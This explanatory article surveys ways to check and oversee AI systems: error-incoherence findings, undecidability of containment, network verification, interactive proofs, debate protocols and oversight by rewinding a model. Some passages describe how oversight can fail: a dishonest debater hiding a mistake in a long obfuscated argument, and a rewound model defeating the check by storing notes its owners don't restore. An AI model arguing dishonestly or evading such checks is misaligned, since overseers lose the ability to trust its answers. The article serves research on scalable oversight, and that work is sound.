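Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent writes the same function many times, and a test scores each attempt 1 or 0.

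- If every attempt fails, the average score is 0. Bias² is 1 and variance is 0, so error-incoherence is 0%.
- If one attempt in five fails, the average score is 0.8. Bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. This might be because harder questions take longer, so the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent. The team concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

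On some questions, a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model writes it, so difficulty may not be the only other explanation. The experiments also didn't vary how computationally hard the tasks were, so they don't show whether approximation causes the randomness.

The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that in most of the paper's experiments, errors became more consistent with size or stayed the same. It also argues that the measure reveals little about danger, because a model with a tiny error can be highly "incoherent". In the function example, error-incoherence always equals the success rate, so an agent that fails once in 100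 attempts would score 99%. The "Hot Mess" researchers agreed with some of the criticism and planned to clarify that they had studied only how consistent errors are across repeated attempts.

Random errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent can average answers before it acts, but it often can't undo an action and try again. Repeated tests can also show how often random errors occur, but not when the next one will happen.

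### Can one program check all others?

Developers could try to prove in advance that an agent will never do certain things, instead of predicting its actions. No method can do this for every program. Suppose a checker could always decide whether an agent will ever open a certain valve. To find out whether a program P stops, a programmer could write an agent that runs P in a simulation, where P can't reach the valve, and then opens the valve. This agent opens the valve if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

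Henry Rice published the general result in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, no algorithm can decide which programs have it, unless all programs have it or none do.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues apply this argument to advanced AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). Even with a precise definition of harm, no program could decide for every possible AI whether it would cause harm.

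Developers don't need to judge every possible program, however. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm can solve the halting problem for *some* inputs. Developers could use a checker that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and run only the agents it labels "safe". They could also build agents that are easy to check. Suppose every signal to the valve passes through a final instruction that keeps the valve shut whenever the pressure is above 5 bar. Anyone can then verify that the agent never opens the valve above 5 bar, however complicated the rest of it is.

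A checker that never approves an unsafe agent must also fail to approve some safe ones. Otherwise a programmer could run the checker alongside a simulation of the agent and wait until either the checker approved the agent or the simulated valve opened. This would settle every case, which no program can do. "Opens the valve above 5 bar" is also much easier to define than "causes harm".

### Can a system reach a bad state?

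Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all their possible states. But if the system has a compact description, deciding whether it can reach a bad state is a planning problem in which the bad state is the goal and every possible event is an action, so it is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning. For the hardware designs that Zhang and colleagues studied, the question was whether a bad state could be reached within a limit of up to 100 steps.

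Designers can make a short proof of safety possible. Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots, one narrow aisle where two robots would collide, and a single key to that aisle. A robot may enter only if it has the key and may pass the key on only after leaving. The statement "any robot in the aisle has the key" is true when the aisle is empty, and no permitted action can make it false. Since only one robot can have the key at a time, two robots are never in the aisle together.

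Checking this proof requires looking at each type of action once, not at every arrangement of 50 robots. Finding such a statement for an arbitrary system can be very hard, but these designers chose the rule with the proof in mind.

### Verifying neural networks

A trained neural network has no such rules. Much of the research on verifying networks concerns those built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 otherwise. Even a network with one layer of ReLUs can encode a dinner problem:

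1. Make an input between 0 and 1 for each guest.
2. For the condition "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cleo comes", compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). If each guest is 0 or 1, this is 1 when at least one of them comes and 0 otherwise. Where a condition requires a guest to stay away, use 1 − x instead of x.
3. For each guest x, compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
4. Add up the results of step 2 in one output and those of step 3 in another.

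For 300 guests and 1,000 conditions, this takes 1,600 ReLUs. A suitable guest list exists if and only if some input makes the first output 1,000 and the second 0. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presented a verification program and proved that questions of this type about ReLU networks are NP-complete.

If a verifier fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network becomes linear, and linear programming can settle that case. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers avoid most of these by calculating bounds. For example, if x is between 1 and 3, a ReLU with input 2x − 1 is always on, because its input is between 1 and 5. The verifier needs to try both cases only for ReLUs that could be either on or off. Reluplex also puts off this splitting for as long as it can, though the number of cases may still grow exponentially, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*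 (2021).

Katz and colleagues tested their program on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifiers can now handle much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning program settled 3,164 of about 3,400 tasks in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

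Many of these tasks only involve checking whether small changes to one image can alter the network's answer, and a proof for one image doesn't cover any other. Even for such limited checks, in a separate test with six image networks, the winning program couldn't settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each, and for one network it failed in 14% of cases. Vision transformers are hard to verify, so one set of robustness tasks in the competition used versions with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Large language models are transformers with billions of parameters, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer that a verifier could use.

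Verifiers can also be wrong. The fourth-place program gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't yet require a checkable proof when a program reports that none exists.

### Questioning a stronger party

A judge can sometimes check a claim by questioning a more capable party, even one the judge doesn't trust. Suppose you want to convince a color-blind judge that two socks have different colors. The judge hides the socks, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks you whether they were swapped. If the socks had the same color, you could only guess, and you would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

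Researchers call such a procedure an interactive proof. Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge can use one to check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, if the party answering the judge's questions has unlimited computing power. The method needs an exact mathematical description of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails when the answer depends on a black box, such as human judgment.

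### Two debaters and a judge

Competition between two parties can overcome this problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting two AI models argue about an answer while a person decides who wins. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below one million, of which there are 78,498. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499, and the other, Bob, disputes this.

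1. Alice has to state how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two numbers must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong.
2. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.
3. After at most 20 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The judge only has to do some addition and one test. Similarly, a beginner who can't judge a professional's move in Go can still count the score at the end of the game. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play as well as possible, a polynomial-time judge can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE. They present this as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all such problems.

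But Bob has to know which half has the wrong count. If Alice claimed to know how many primes have up to 300 digits, the debate would take about 1,000 rounds and the judge's task would still be easy. But the best known method for counting these primes takes around 10¹⁵⁰ steps, so Bob couldn't tell which half to choose. Beth Barnes described a related problem in 2020, now known as obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater can't find in a reasonable time.

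### Making honesty affordable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Roughly, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob picks a step he says is wrong, and a person judges only that step. If the models have drafted a contract, a lawyer might have to read only a few sentences, however long the contract is. This works only if Alice can write out reasoning that people could check completely, given enough time, so it doesn't help with problems that no feasible amount of reasoning can solve.

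The same three researchers addressed obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their method lets an honest debater win using about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, if small errors in parts of the argument don't change the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), by Li, Xun and colleagues including Brown-Cohen, simplified the method. Suppose the debaters agree that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it.

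- If Alice says that 66 papers do, but the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't. Bob can pick one at random and has about a one-in-four chance of exposing the error. With ten picks, his chance is about 95%.
- If Alice says that 50 papers do, a single error would change the result, so Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

Each paper's correctness can become the subject of the next round. If every round gives Bob a one-in-four chance, he has at least a 1/64 chance of reaching a false statement after three rounds, although the whole argument may contain 99³ = 970,299 statements at that level. Bob can repeat the procedure until he is almost certain to find an error. Li and colleagues proved that no method that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better.

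In this version, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This helps in training, because learning players may never reach an equilibrium. But many arguments are inherently sensitive to a single error. If a plan has 99 steps and fails when any one of them fails, Bob has only a one-in-99 chance of finding a single bad step by picking one at random.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes one early experiment that found no benefit to judges from debate, and later ones that found debate made them more accurate.

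### Checking a single model by rewinding it

Debate also requires at least one of the models to argue for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by questioning a single model and restoring it to an earlier saved state. The restored model doesn't remember the judge's earlier questions, so it can't adapt a false story to fit them, as a human suspect could.

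The method works if changing a small share of the human judgments behind the result wouldn't change the result. If that share is 1%, the judge needs on the order of 100 human judgments, however many the full computation involves. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of the human, the judge needed about 76 judgments, while the largest computation used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that its owners don't restore.
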